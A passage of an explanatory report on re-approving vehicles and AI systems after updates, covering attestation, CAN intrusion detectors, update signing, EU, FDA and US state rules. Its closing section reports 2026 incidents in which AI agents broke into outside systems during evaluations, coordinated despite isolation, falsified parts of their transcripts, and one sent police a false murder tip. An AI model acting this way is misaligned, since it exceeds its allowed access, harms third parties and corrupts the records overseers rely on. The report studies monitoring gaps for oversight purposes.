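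*On the Verification of Control Flow Attestation Evidence* (2024) describes a four-step exchange between a checker and a device. The checker sends a challenge, normally a random number it has never used before. The device combines the challenge with its measurements and signs the result with a secret key. It sends the signed report back, and the checker compares the measurements with those of approved software. According to *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing* (2026), the challenge has to be fresh because an attacker could otherwise answer with a report that the device produced before the tampering.

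The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards, separates the party that judges the report from the party that acts on the verdict. For example, a testing laboratory could judge the reports from the supermarket's delivery robots, and the supermarket could decide which robots leave the depot. The laboratory would still need the maker's list of approved measurements, and its own checking software could be faulty. *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes* (2026) describes a weakness in how one open-source checker handled the freshness of challenges.

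A pass is good evidence that the device loaded approved code, though that code may itself be flawed, as it was in the Jeeps. An attacker may also be able to run approved code in the wrong order without changing the stored program, a problem that *TRACES* (2024) treats separately from ordinary attestation. The check also covers only what the device measures. If a robot hashes its program but not the file that holds its neural network, somebody could replace the network and the robot would still pass.

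Cars are harder to check than robots because they contain many small computers that must start almost instantly. Verifying all of a computer's software before it starts generally takes longer than the 50 to 100 milliseconds allowed, according to *A Runtime Decentralized Attestation and Coordinated Repair Framework for Securing Automotive ECUs* (2026). One proposal is to check the software when the driver switches the car off, though this could miss tampering while the car is parked. Another is to have one computer check the rest, which makes that computer the obvious target for attackers. A third is to have the computers check each other.

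### Which vehicles have a known flaw?

A component list, often called a software bill of materials, records every library and supplier's program in a software version. When somebody publishes a vulnerability, the manufacturer searches its lists for the affected component. If the lists are good, this takes minutes and requires no physical access to a vehicle.

After finding a match, the maker has to check whether the component is one of the affected versions, whether the vehicle's software includes the faulty function, and whether an attacker could reach it. A flaw in a library's video decoder doesn't matter much in a brake controller that never decodes video. Whether an attacker could reach a flaw depends on the vehicle's current connections, so the maker should record why it judged a flaw unreachable and reconsider that judgement when the connections change. For example, a previously harmless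 flaw may matter once the supermarket's robots start opening street doors by radio.

A search that finds nothing shows only that no listed component had a matching published vulnerability that day. It can't find unpublished flaws, or flaws in components that a supplier left off the list. A maker that keeps lists only for the vehicle will also miss flaws in the servers that send it commands. The University of Gothenburg's *Your car's weakest spot may not be in the car* reports on a comparison of 413 automotive vulnerabilities from 2022 to 2024 with those of the previous decade, which found that flaws had shifted from the car's own computers to the apps and cloud services connected to it. Part of this shift may come from where researchers look, since a phone app is much easier to obtain and test than a brake controller.

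### Watching the network inside a vehicle

The computers in most cars exchange messages over a Controller Area Network (CAN), which has no built-in security. An intruder who reaches the network may be able to add forged messages, silence a computer, or silence a computer and send messages in its place. This last attack is the hardest to notice because the messages keep their usual timing. Intrusion detectors learn what normal traffic looks like and raise an alarm when traffic differs from it.

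Koltai, Ács and Gazdag (2026), in *CAN We Trust Your Results?*, tested five attack detectors on seven public data sets, mostly recordings from real vehicles. They mainly used measures such as the F1 score, which combines the share of attacks a detector finds with the share of its alarms that are genuine. One detector scored 89% on a Renault Clio but 30% on an Opel Astra, where it was no better than chance at telling attacks from normal network traffic. Because the attacks were identical, the difference probably came from the two cars' normal traffic. A manufacturer therefore can't assume that a detector that works on one model will work on the next.

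Two neural-network detectors, CANShield and CANet, had the following results at their best settings on two real cars, one on a roller test stand and the other recorded on ordinary roads.

| Detector | Car | Attack traffic detected | Normal traffic wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CANShield | Test stand | 56% | 0.2% |
| CANShield | Road | 81% | 50% |
| CANet | Test stand | 48% | 26% |
| CANet | Road | 17% | 2% |

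None of these results would be good enough for a fleet. If a detector gives one verdict per second, even a false alarm rate of 0.2% means about seven false alarms per hour of driving. Alarms at that rate are useful only if software groups and filters them before a person sees them. *Towards Practical Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) also cites high false alarm rates as a limit on how useful such detectors are in practice.

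Detection also depends on the attack. The detector that did best at spotting a flood of messages, with an F1 score of 94%, scored only 6% when the attack stopped a computer from sending messages. *Vehicular Intrusion Detection System for Controller Area Network* (2025), which reran published detectors, describes one that performed poorly on attacks using diagnostic messages. These messages have no regular pattern even in normal use, so the detector had nothing to compare them with.

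High published scores may also be misleading. In one widely used data set, the researchers recorded the attacks in a stationary car and the normal traffic in a moving one, so a detector could score well just by recognizing whether the car was moving. A preliminary analysis, *On the Real-World Applicability of Automotive CAN Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026), found that models trained on common data sets tend to learn shortcuts of this kind. Koltai and colleagues also found that two columns of results in a widely cited paper had apparently been swapped, which made its detector look better than it was. The original researchers confirmed the inconsistency.

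Koltai and colleagues did not test their detector against attackers who know how it works and adapt to it, and they say the field has paid this problem little attention. The absence of an alarm is therefore weak evidence that nobody has broken in, though an alarm is still a reason to investigate. An authority auditing a maker's monitoring should ask for detection and false alarm rates for each kind of attack, measured on the model it is approving.

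### A simpler controller in reserve

A runtime monitor checks whether a machine is about to do something dangerous, whatever the cause. In the Simplex design, which Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed in the 1990s, a complex controller normally operates the machine. A second controller can do little more than stop safely, but it is simple enough for engineers to analyse thoroughly. A small decision program repeatedly checks whether the second controller could still prevent an accident if it took over, and switches to it before it would be too late.

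Suppose a delivery robot travels at 1.5 metres per second and can brake at 1.5 metres per second squared. It needs 0.75 metres to stop. If the handover takes 0.2 seconds, the robot travels another 0.3 metres before it starts braking. The decision program must therefore hand over control before a stationary obstacle is within 1.05 metres, plus a margin for sensor error.

This calculation does not depend on the complex controller, so the maker can replace the robot's neural network every month without invalidating the argument that the robot will stop in time. The brakes, the sensor, the top speed and the decision program must stay the same. This saves a lot of repeated testing for a product that changes often.

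An attacker can defeat the design by tampering with the parts it relies on. If a false sensor reading shows a wall five metres away when it is one metre away, the handover comes too late. If all three programs run on one poorly protected computer, an intruder may be able to switch off the monitor. The monitor also enforces only the rules its designers wrote, so a rule about collisions won't stop a hijacked robot from opening a street door. Stopping isn't always safe either. A robot can wait on a pavement, but a car needs a fallback that doesn't leave it stopped on a level crossing.

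### Getting a fix to the fleet

Before installing an update, a vehicle checks the update's digital signature. A valid signature shows that someone with the maker's signing key signed the update and that nobody has altered it since. If the maker keeps a single key on an online server, anyone who breaks into that server can sign malicious software for every vehicle.

Uptane, an open design for vehicle updates, divides control over updates between two repositories. The image repository lists all the software the maker has released, and staff sign the list with keys they keep offline. The director repository works online and selects the version each vehicle should install. The vehicle's main update computer accepts software only if its details match in both repositories. An intruder who takes over the director can choose an unsuitable combination of genuine programs but can't introduce a new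 program. Vehicles also reject expired lists and older version numbers, which makes it harder for an attacker to keep them on outdated software.

None of this helps if a dishonest employee puts malicious code into the update before anyone signs it, because the signature only proves that the update wasn't changed after signing.

A faulty update can disable a whole fleet, so careful makers release updates in stages. Suppose an update fails on one vehicle in 1,000. If the maker sends it to 100 vehicles first, the chance of seeing a failure is only 10%. With 3,000 vehicles, the chance is 95%. Staging is much less effective against a hidden weakness, because an attacker may wait until the whole fleet has it. The delay from staging is also dangerous when the update fixes a security flaw, because once the first vehicles have the fix, attackers can compare the old and new software to find the flaw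 while the other vehicles are still vulnerable.

Many devices keep the previous version in spare memory and return to it if the new one won't start. This rollback is useful when an update has an ordinary bug, but rolling back a security fix restores the vulnerability. The maker therefore needs to decide, for each update, whether a vehicle may keep operating after a rollback. A vehicle can keep driving on the old version if a change to the cabin display fails, but it should stay in the depot if the failed update was meant to fix a serious flaw in the brakes.

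### Rechecking only what changed

Repeating every test after every update would be too slow, so the maker has to work out which evidence an update affects. Many carmakers base their security processes on ISO/SAE 21434, an engineering standard that covers a vehicle from first design to disposal and includes a method for assessing risk. *Security Engineering for ISO 21434* (Dantas, Nigam and Ruess, 2020), which is based on a draft of the standard, proposes a way to keep such an assessment up to date. It mentions a claim that changing a single line of code in aviation can cost millions of dollars.

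One example, taken from the standard itself, is a headlamp that dips automatically when another car approaches. Engineers first describe the system and ask what harm could result if someone interfered with it. If the lamp went out unexpectedly at night, the effect on safety would be "major". They then look for ways an attacker could cause this. A forged message telling the lamp to switch off could enter through the navigation computer's mobile connection and pass through a gateway to the lamp's switch.

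Next they rate how feasible the attack is, based on the time, skill, equipment, knowledge and access it needs. In the example, the hardest step takes an expert 14 days with standard equipment, and feasibility is rated "high". Combined with major harm, this gives a risk of 4 on a scale of 1 to 5. A second threat, flooding the network so that the driver can't switch the lamp on in the morning, has a risk of 2. Dantas and colleagues stress that the feasibility figures are only samples.

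One proposal is to write the design and the rules of reasoning in a logic language that software can process. The software found three routes to the headlamp's network, from Bluetooth, the mobile connection and the diagnostic socket, and recommended a firewall between the gateway and the headlamp system.

The design then changes to allow software updates to the computer that controls the lamp. The engineers add one possible threat, that somebody installs unauthorised code on this computer. The software finds that an attacker could reach the computer from the same three entry points and suggests a security monitor that controls who may write to it. The monitor could run on the computer or in front of it as a separate device. Running it on the computer may be better for performance, because a separate device would have to inspect every message from the gateway. Finally, the software generates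 a new security argument that combines the old threats with the new one.

The engineers don't have to reassess the harm from a dark headlamp, because the update function doesn't change that harm. But they should recheck the firewall's rules, because updates now have to pass through the firewall.

This method is promising for frequent updates, but Dantas and colleagues showed it on one small example and didn't measure how much work it saved. The software can check that a conclusion follows from the description of the vehicle, but not that the description is complete. If nobody records that the supermarket's robots can now open doors, the software won't find attacks that depend on that ability.

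### One braking update from report to approval

Suppose a manufacturer has 400 driverless minibuses in service. A researcher reports a flaw in a software library that their brake controllers use to read messages. A malformed message can make a controller restart, which delays braking.

The component lists show that 260 minibuses have the library and that 180 of them run a version with the faulty function. Remote attestation confirms that the minibuses are running the versions in the maker's records. The maker had assumed that an attacker would need to open the vehicle to send messages to the brake controller, but the report describes a way to send them through the remote diagnostics service. The maker therefore raises the risk rating to 5, switches off remote diagnostics and limits the 180 minibuses to 20 km/h. It also searches old network records for malformed messages and finds none, which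 is only mildly reassuring.

The engineers replace the library and add a check on every message. The check delays braking by 20 milliseconds, so at 36 km/h a minibus travels 20 centimetres further before it starts to slow down. They go through the evidence for the existing approval:

| Existing evidence | What the engineers do |
|---|---|
| Tests of brake discs and hydraulics | Reuse them, since the hardware is the same |
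| Tests of pedestrian recognition | Reuse them after confirming that this software and its messages to the brakes are unchanged |
| Stopping-distance tests | Repeat the hardest cases, such as a full minibus on a wet road |
| Attack tests on the brake controller | Repeat them and add the reported attack |
| Handover distance for the simple backup controller | Recalculate it with the longer delay |
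| Intrusion detector's results | Repeat them, since new message timing could cause false alarms |
| Security risk assessment | Keep the parts on other systems and reassess every route to the brakes |

In the hardest repeated test, the stopping distance rises from 11.5 to 11.7 metres, within the 12-metre limit. Because braking is part of the type approval, the maker has to notify the authority before releasing the update. It sends the new results and its reasons for reusing the other results. The authority should examine those reasons at least as closely as the new tests. If the engineers are wrong that the messages from the pedestrian-recognition software are unchanged, nobody will run the test that would reveal the mistake.

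On day 21 the authority extends the approval. The maker signs the update, adds its measurements to the approved list and sends it to five minibuses at a depot. Forty more get it the next day. One of those forty fails to start the new version and returns to the old one, so it stays in the depot until a technician repairs it. The remaining 135 get the update after that, except for two in a workshop with their batteries disconnected.

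Attestation then confirms the new version on 178 minibuses, and the maker lifts their speed limit. The maker also removes the vulnerable version from the approved list, so the two minibuses in the workshop can't return to service without the update. The 80 minibuses without the faulty function keep their old software. The maker records why they were exempt, because a later update that switched the function on would make them vulnerable too.

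### Testing buses inside a mountain

In that example, the maker writes the component lists, supplies the approved measurements and holds the signing keys, so an owner who doesn't fully trust the maker needs someone else to test the vehicle.

In summer 2025, Ruter, Oslo's public transport company, arranged a security test of two ordinary electric buses with human drivers. One was a new model from the Chinese maker Yutong, and the other was a three-year-old model from the Dutch maker VDL. The testers took the buses into a mine to block outside signals (Fortune, 2025).

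Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that the cameras on the VDL and Yutong buses had no internet connection. The VDL bus couldn't receive over-the-air updates, but the Yutong bus could, and Yutong could access the system that controls its battery and power supply through a mobile connection. Ruter concluded that Yutong could in theory stop the bus or make it unusable. Experts also found vulnerabilities in an update platform that Yutong and other companies use, and the platform's provider has since fixed them.

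Yutong called remote control "technically impossible", according to Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*. The company said that the bus's communications unit has no physical connection to the steering, propulsion or brakes, and that updates need the operator's approval and affect only comfort, interface and diagnostic functions. This doesn't fully answer Ruter, whose finding concerned the battery and power supply, because a bus can't run without power even if nobody can steer it remotely. Yutong's description of what updates can affect is also hard to reconcile with the access that Ruter reported.

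The test is good evidence that Yutong had this access, but not that the company has misused it or intends to. It is also a poor comparison of Chinese and Dutch makers because the VDL bus was older. Sustainable Bus points out that other new buses, including a Mercedes model, can also receive updates over the air.

Breivik and Tjomsland (2026), in *ITS Norway mener*, write that the buses Norway had bought so far met all the authorities' requirements. The independent test therefore revealed a risk that the requirements had allowed. Tjomsland has an interest in more tests because he works on Lion Cage, a project involved in testing the buses, but the point is hard to dispute.

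Ruter responded with stricter purchasing requirements and firewalls. The Yutong bus has only one route between its critical systems and the outside world, so it is fairly easy to isolate. Ruter also plans to delay incoming updates so it can examine them first. That may be difficult, since Breivik and Tjomsland say makers encrypt their updates and don't give owners open access to them. Ruter could still delay an update it can't read until the maker explains it, but it would then have to rely on the maker's explanation.

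Some people in Norway suggested simply removing the SIM card. Breivik and Tjomsland reply that Ruter's test never demonstrated this, and that further tests in autumn 2026 would examine it. A modern vehicle can also receive signals by Wi-Fi, Bluetooth or satellite, and may have a second, built-in SIM that is hard to find.

RSIS's *Vehicles with OTA Capabilities* (2026), a commentary from a Singapore research institute, says that a British investigation agreed that remotely disabling the buses was technically possible but found no evidence of sabotage, and that Britain kept buying them. Denmark had 262 Yutong buses when it began looking into the problem. *Norske forskere kørte en kinesisk elbus ind i en nedlagt mine* (Hemmer-Hansen, 2026) reports that Movia, the country's largest transport company, decided in September 2026 to tighten security.

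Norway's government was considering a cap on Chinese buses in August 2026. Solberg (2026) reports in *Regjeringen vurderer maksgrense for kinesiske busser* that by 2033, without new measures, about 60% of Norway's buses could come from countries with which it has no security cooperation. A cap would limit how many buses one maker or government could stop at once, but it wouldn't make any individual bus more secure.

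Singapore's twenty Yutong buses can't receive updates over the air, according to RSIS. Authorised staff have to connect a cable to each bus to update it. This prevents the over-the-air access that worried Ruter and is quite practical for twenty buses, but an urgent security fix could take weeks to install across a fleet of several thousand.

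## How could AI models and agents be recertified after release?

An AI agent has a less clear boundary than a bus, whose computers an inspector can list. The agent combines a model with instructions, software tools and access to accounts, and several companies may control the parts. For example, a retailer might use an agent to draft replies to customers' emails. In March the retailer lets it issue refunds of up to €200, so anyone who can trick it with a carefully worded email could now gain money. An authority that approves models would miss this change because the model is the same. In June the model's supplier replaces it with a newer version, and the old test results describe a model that is no longer in use. An authority that approves uses might miss that change, since the agent still does the same job.

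### Approving a use in a context

*Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems* proposes approving a system separately for each combination of use and context. The developer begins by describing the system's modules, the contexts in which it should work, what counts as success in each, and the variations it has to tolerate. Early-phase testing takes place in the laboratory and on mathematical models, often before the system is built. In transitional testing, engineers run the system under close control, in realistic simulations or somewhere like an industrial park, and look for conditions in which it fails. In confirmatory testing, the system does its real job within the approved combinations, under heavy monitoring that eases as evidence builds up. If something unexpected happens, the system can return to any earlier stage.

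The worked example has a drone and a wheeled robot delivering parcels in the same streets. The drone may fly only while it has a wireless connection. It loses the connection with probability p₁ and lands where it is, then reconnects with probability p₂ and can take off again. Landing on the robot counts as an incident. The drone's designer doesn't control the robot, so the model has the robot move at random. Software then works out the flying policy with the best chance of reaching the destination before any incident.

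At first the designer knows little about either probability and assumes they are equal, since both depend on signal strength. On that assumption the drone succeeds at least about 93% of the time. If later tests show that the two probabilities differ, the designer returns to the early phase and recalculates for each combination of values. The authority can then attach a measurable condition to the approval, such as p₁ not exceeding 0.15. Because concrete buildings weaken the signal, a suburb might meet this condition while a city doesn't. The authority would then approve delivery in the suburb, but delivery in the city would have to wait for a better radio or more transmitters.

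A service that failed on up to seven trips in 100 would be hard to license, but the figure only illustrates the method. A bigger problem for security is that p₁ describes bad reception, whereas an attacker with a jammer can cut the connection at the moment the robot is underneath, however good the reception usually is.

Another version of the example works much better here. The drone is allowed to land on the roofs of buildings, and it crosses between them only when it can avoid a collision. The resulting policy works for any values of p₁ and p₂, so jamming should cause delays rather than crashes. The drone may have to wait on a roof for a very long time, so the designer has to add battery charge to the model. When such a guarantee is available, an authority worried about attackers should prefer it to one that depends on a measured failure rate.

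Under dynamic certification, the retailer's agent would need fresh approval in March because issuing refunds is a new use. The supermarket's delivery robots would also need it before they opened any street doors. It is less clear whether the June replacement would need approval, because the scheme allows for changes to modules but has no rule for how large a change must be to require new testing. The scheme also suits machines with a few jobs better than general-purpose agents. If an agent can do anything a person can do in a web browser, the list of uses and contexts is practically endless, and the authority would have to group them so broadly that it might miss a change like the refunds.

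### Inspecting and approving the model

Pin-Yu Chen, who researches the robustness of AI at IBM, has proposed inspecting AI models regularly, as cars are. *Cars Require Regular Inspection, Why Should AI Models Be Any Different?*, published by Technology Networks, describes a process with two stages. Inspectors first look for hidden threats, such as inputs altered to mislead the model. Engineers then fix what the inspectors found and return the model to use. The article cites a 2020 survey in which 25 of 28 organisations did not know how to secure their machine-learning systems. The survey is small, but it explains why Chen wanted a standard procedure.

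Car inspections look mainly for wear, but a model with fixed parameters doesn't wear out, so its inspectors would have to test it with new attacks each time. Retraining a model to resist one attack can also change its behaviour elsewhere, whereas replacing a car's brake pads doesn't affect the rest of the car. Inspectors therefore have to test the repaired model again. Chen's inspection relies on in-house testing, but few countries would let car owners certify their own cars.

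*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes an outside regulator to approve frontier models (the most capable general-purpose ones). The process borrows mainly from the FAA's approval of aircraft designs and partly from the FDA's approval of drugs. A developer would need permission before training any model above a set amount of computing power. During training, the developer and the regulator would agree on a list of requirements and an experiment to test each one. The regulator would repeat a sample of the experiments, preferably without telling the developer which, and could build a private set of tests. An approved model would come with a "deployment card" listing the permitted conditions of use, and any other use would be illegal.

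After release, the developer and the regulator would periodically test the model with the latest methods for drawing out its abilities, because new tools can make an old model more capable. Developers would report incidents and near misses, and inspectors would visit sites as often as the risk warranted. A developer that wanted to adjust a model to fix a flaw would notify the regulator, which would test a sample of the changed behaviour while the model stayed in service. This is sensible for urgent security fixes, but the public would use the new version before the regulator had finished checking it.

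The approval itself would not need regular renewal, on the grounds that new frontier models come out so quickly. This reasoning depends on people no longer using old models, and often they still do. Claude Haiku 4.5 was about nine months old when it was involved in one of the incidents below. Attackers may also know an old model better than newer ones.

*Certified Safe* supports the comparison with aviation by noting that only two people had died on American commercial flights since 2010. That figure leaves out the 346 people who died on 737 MAX aircraft flown by two foreign airlines. The FAA had approved the aircraft's design, so the figure is better evidence of the safety of American airlines than of the reliability of design approval.

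Approving the model would catch the retailer's June change. It would catch the March change only if the deployment card covered refunds, and a card that covered such details for every customer of a general-purpose model would be enormous. An authority that controls sales would also have little power over a model that the developer only uses internally, and the proposal lists unsanctioned internal use among its main enforcement problems.

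### Licences that expire

In *AI Deployment Authorisation*, Saparning (2026) proposes a licence that covers the whole deployment: the model, its data, the actions it can take, the people who supervise it, the means of shutting it down and the intended use. Both of the retailer's changes would alter something on that list. Each licence would also apply to only one jurisdiction and one field, so a hospital in France and a port in Texas would need separate licences for the same model.

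The authority would score the deployment from 0 to 100 on risk, alignment (how well it follows human goals and rules), effects on third parties, human control, and the quality of its records. Each score would have to reach its own threshold, so good records couldn't make up for a shutdown switch that doesn't work. In safety-critical settings, the lower end of each score's confidence interval would also have to reach the threshold. If the threshold for control is 80, an agent that scores 82 with an interval from 74 to 90 could work in an office but not in a power station.

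An approved deployment gets a digitally signed certificate with an expiry date. Hospitals, insurers and regulators can check it automatically, much as a browser checks a website's certificate. The authority can suspend or revoke the certificate after an incident, after a change beyond the approved scope, or if the evidence behind it turns out to be wrong.

The rule has a mistake. Saparning defines risk as the expected probability and severity of harm, but requires the risk score to be at or above the threshold, so a more dangerous system would pass more easily. Presumably a high score is meant to indicate low risk, as a human reader would guess, but a computer that issues licences would apply the rule as written.

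Saparning also relies too much on cryptography. Each piece of evidence gets a hash, and a mismatch is supposed to expose fake audits. But a mismatch shows only that the evidence was changed after it was hashed. If the auditor invented the results, the hash will still match.

The expiry date is the most useful part of the proposal because it ends a permission unless somebody shows that it should continue. Without one, somebody has to find a reason to end the permission, which is hard when the only evidence is in the developer's logs. But if the term is short, tired officials may approve renewals without checking them properly, and if it is long, the permission will last well after the attack methods in the original tests are out of date. Automatic revocation also gives attackers a new target. If hospitals' systems stop when a certificate is no longer valid, somebody who can forge a revocation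 can stop them all without breaking into any of them. Saparning describes no trial, so nobody knows how often these or other problems would occur.

### The FDA's change plans

Medical regulators have a working method for products that change often. A US manufacturer normally needs new FDA permission before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, the law has let manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. Under the FDA's guidance for AI devices, final since December 2024, the plan should include a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the protocol and the device keeps its intended use.

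For example, a program might flag chest X-rays of adults that seem to show a collapsed lung. Its plan allows retraining on images from new brands of scanner if the new version finds at least 92% of collapsed lungs and wrongly flags no more than 10% of healthy ones in a fixed set of test images. A retrained version that finds 93% and wrongly flags 9% can be released at once, but one that finds 95% and wrongly flags 12% cannot be released. If the manufacturer wants the program to read children's X-rays, it needs a new decision from the FDA.

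With a change plan, the regulator approves a range of future versions in advance, which saves time for both sides. But the plan can only cover changes that the manufacturer foresees, and manufacturers don't know what attackers will try. US law deals with attacks separately. Since 2023, makers of connected medical devices have had to give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities and a list of software components. The agency generally doesn't require a new application for an update that only strengthens security. Even with both sets of rules, a change plan that sets thresholds only for accuracy leaves a gap, because a retrained version could be just as accurate as the old one but much easier to fool. The plan's protocol should therefore include attack tests too.

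The method requires the device to have one narrow job and a number that measures how well it does that job. The retailer could probably write such a plan for refunds, with limits on the amount and on the share of fraudulent requests that succeed, but nobody could write one for everything a frontier model might do.

### Europe's rule on substantial modification

The EU's AI Act also lets providers plan changes in advance. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must show that it meets the Act's requirements, including resistance to attacks on the system and its training data. For most uses the Act lists as high-risk, the provider makes this assessment itself. Article 72 then requires post-market monitoring, in which the provider follows a written plan to collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life and check that the system still complies.

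Providers must report serious incidents to the authorities, in most cases within 15 days. Whether an incident is serious depends mainly on the harm, such as a death or a major disruption of critical infrastructure. If an intruder has found a way in but hasn't used it yet, that might not count as a serious incident.

European law requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change after sale that the provider did not plan in the original assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. If a system keeps learning in service, changes that the provider set out in the original documents don't count as substantial modifications. Certificates from outside bodies are already a kind of expiring licence, lasting at most four years for the listed uses and five years for AI in regulated products.

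None of this has been tested much in practice. Under the Digital Omnibus, the high-risk duties apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety law. Separate duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Developers of the most powerful models must test them against attacks, track serious incidents and keep the models secure, but they don't need an authority's approval before release.

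The rule on modification depends on being able to tell whether a changed system is still the same one. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) shows why this is difficult, using the example of a system that sorts a hospital's emergency patients into high and low priority and that its provider has sold to twelve institutions. An outbreak of respiratory disease brings in many more elderly patients than the developers expected. The provider retrains the system overnight for about a month, adds constraints to reduce unfairness by age, and adds explanations of what would have changed a patient's priority. The hospital's engineers make further changes that the provider doesn't supervise. Accuracy stays stable, and the provider insists that the system is the same, but many of the clinicians think it is substantially different and want a full reassessment.

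Under Ferrario's test, a system is new if its function, its documented requirements (such as accuracy, fairness and explainability), or how well it meets them has changed. The hospital's system would count as new because the fairness constraints and explanations changed its requirements, unless the original documents had provided for them.

Applied strictly, the test would be bad for security. An update that makes a system harder to attack changes how well it meets its requirements, so it would create a new system, and the provider would have a reason to delay the update. Ferrario avoids this by allowing some variation in the overall measure of performance. But whether an update creates a new system then depends on how much variation the provider's own documents allow. A single overall measure could also hide a drop in resistance to attack if accuracy improved. Authorities would do better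 to assess resistance to attack separately, and to compare each new version with the one that was originally assessed rather than with the previous version, because many small changes can add up to a large one.

Ferrario also asks when two copies count as the same system. Two airports might buy face-recognition systems that use the same models and are equally accurate, although one is faster. Procurement officials could reasonably treat them as equivalent and refuse to pay extra for speed, but a security tester would want to know what each one connects to. In the hospital case, whether a flaw in one hospital's copy also exists in the other eleven depends on what each hospital's engineers have done. Ferrario finds no test in the Act for when two copies count as the same, and the Act mostly leaves the question to sector-specific rules.

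### Three American state laws

California, New York and Illinois regulate the developers of frontier models but do not license the models themselves. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and review it every year. The framework must explain how they protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. They must also submit to the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. This is unusual because most product law starts at the point of sale.

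California's SB 53 requires developers to publish a report on a new or substantially modified frontier model before releasing it. This is the closest the law comes to recertification, but nobody has to approve the report. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovery, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers above the same revenue threshold to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting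 in 2028.

The audits should help, because under the other two laws the state mostly reviews what developers report about themselves. But a developer may replace its models within a year, before the auditor reports on them. The audits will therefore be more useful for checking the company's processes, as vehicle authorities do under UN Regulation No. 155, than for checking any one model.

California defines a critical incident narrowly. The definition includes losing control of a model in a way that injures someone, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. It almost certainly excludes smaller incidents, such as an agent filing a false report with a public body. The reporting deadline also runs from the day the developer discovers the incident, so a developer with poor monitoring has nothing to report until it notices one.

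### The record of 2026

In 2026 the two largest American AI developers disclosed a series of incidents that give some idea of how well monitoring works. All of them occurred during evaluations or internal use, not customers' use of released products, so they are direct evidence of how closely developers watch their own models but much weaker evidence about released agents.

In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In response, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, proposed that companies log such incidents and have the most serious ones investigated in depth, as The Decoder reported. OpenAI then gave three investigators access. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents meant to work in isolation had exchanged more than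 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently more to learn how the evaluation was scored than to steal the answers.

The most worrying finding for in-service monitoring is that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, though only on a small scale. Transcripts are the main evidence of what an agent did, so a monitoring system that relies on them has the same weakness as an inspector who relies on a car to report its own software number.

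The investigation had limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts. Each was so long that the investigators left much of the reading to AI agents that METR describes as often unreliable. Some of the relevant activity was missing from the data, and the investigators did not examine a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It stands by its conclusions, but acknowledges considering that its report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, a concern that accident investigators with legal powers do not have.

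A search of past transcripts can easily miss security incidents. In July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the scan had missed a set of transcripts, which staff found in August while gathering material to share with METR. Those transcripts revealed a fourth incident, from January.

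The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2%, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is only partly reassuring, because finding four known incidents is an easy test and the reviewer was a model from the same family as the ones under review.

A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) listed less serious cases, in which Claude had run commands on outside servers, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and accessed data that should have required payment or permission. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact".

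In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it sent Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder. Its instructions prohibited several kinds of action but not submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The tip did not harm the investigation, because the website had marked it as spam and no officer received it.

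Police criticised Anthropic for taking two months to detect and report its model's false tip. The dates in Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) suggest it took longer. The model sent the tip on 18 July and Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days later. Until then, the police unknowingly had an invented witness in their records. Anthropic has chosen to withdraw live internet access from all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

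METR's staff had meanwhile been reviewing the section on misalignment in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. Misalignment means that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from the models of July 2026 was low. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities and less to safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version gave them the impression that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

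This review was fairly light and based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto it and didn't change its conclusions. If Jurkovic and colleagues are right about why the risk was low, their judgement stops applying when the company trains a more capable model.

### Evaluators inside the laboratory

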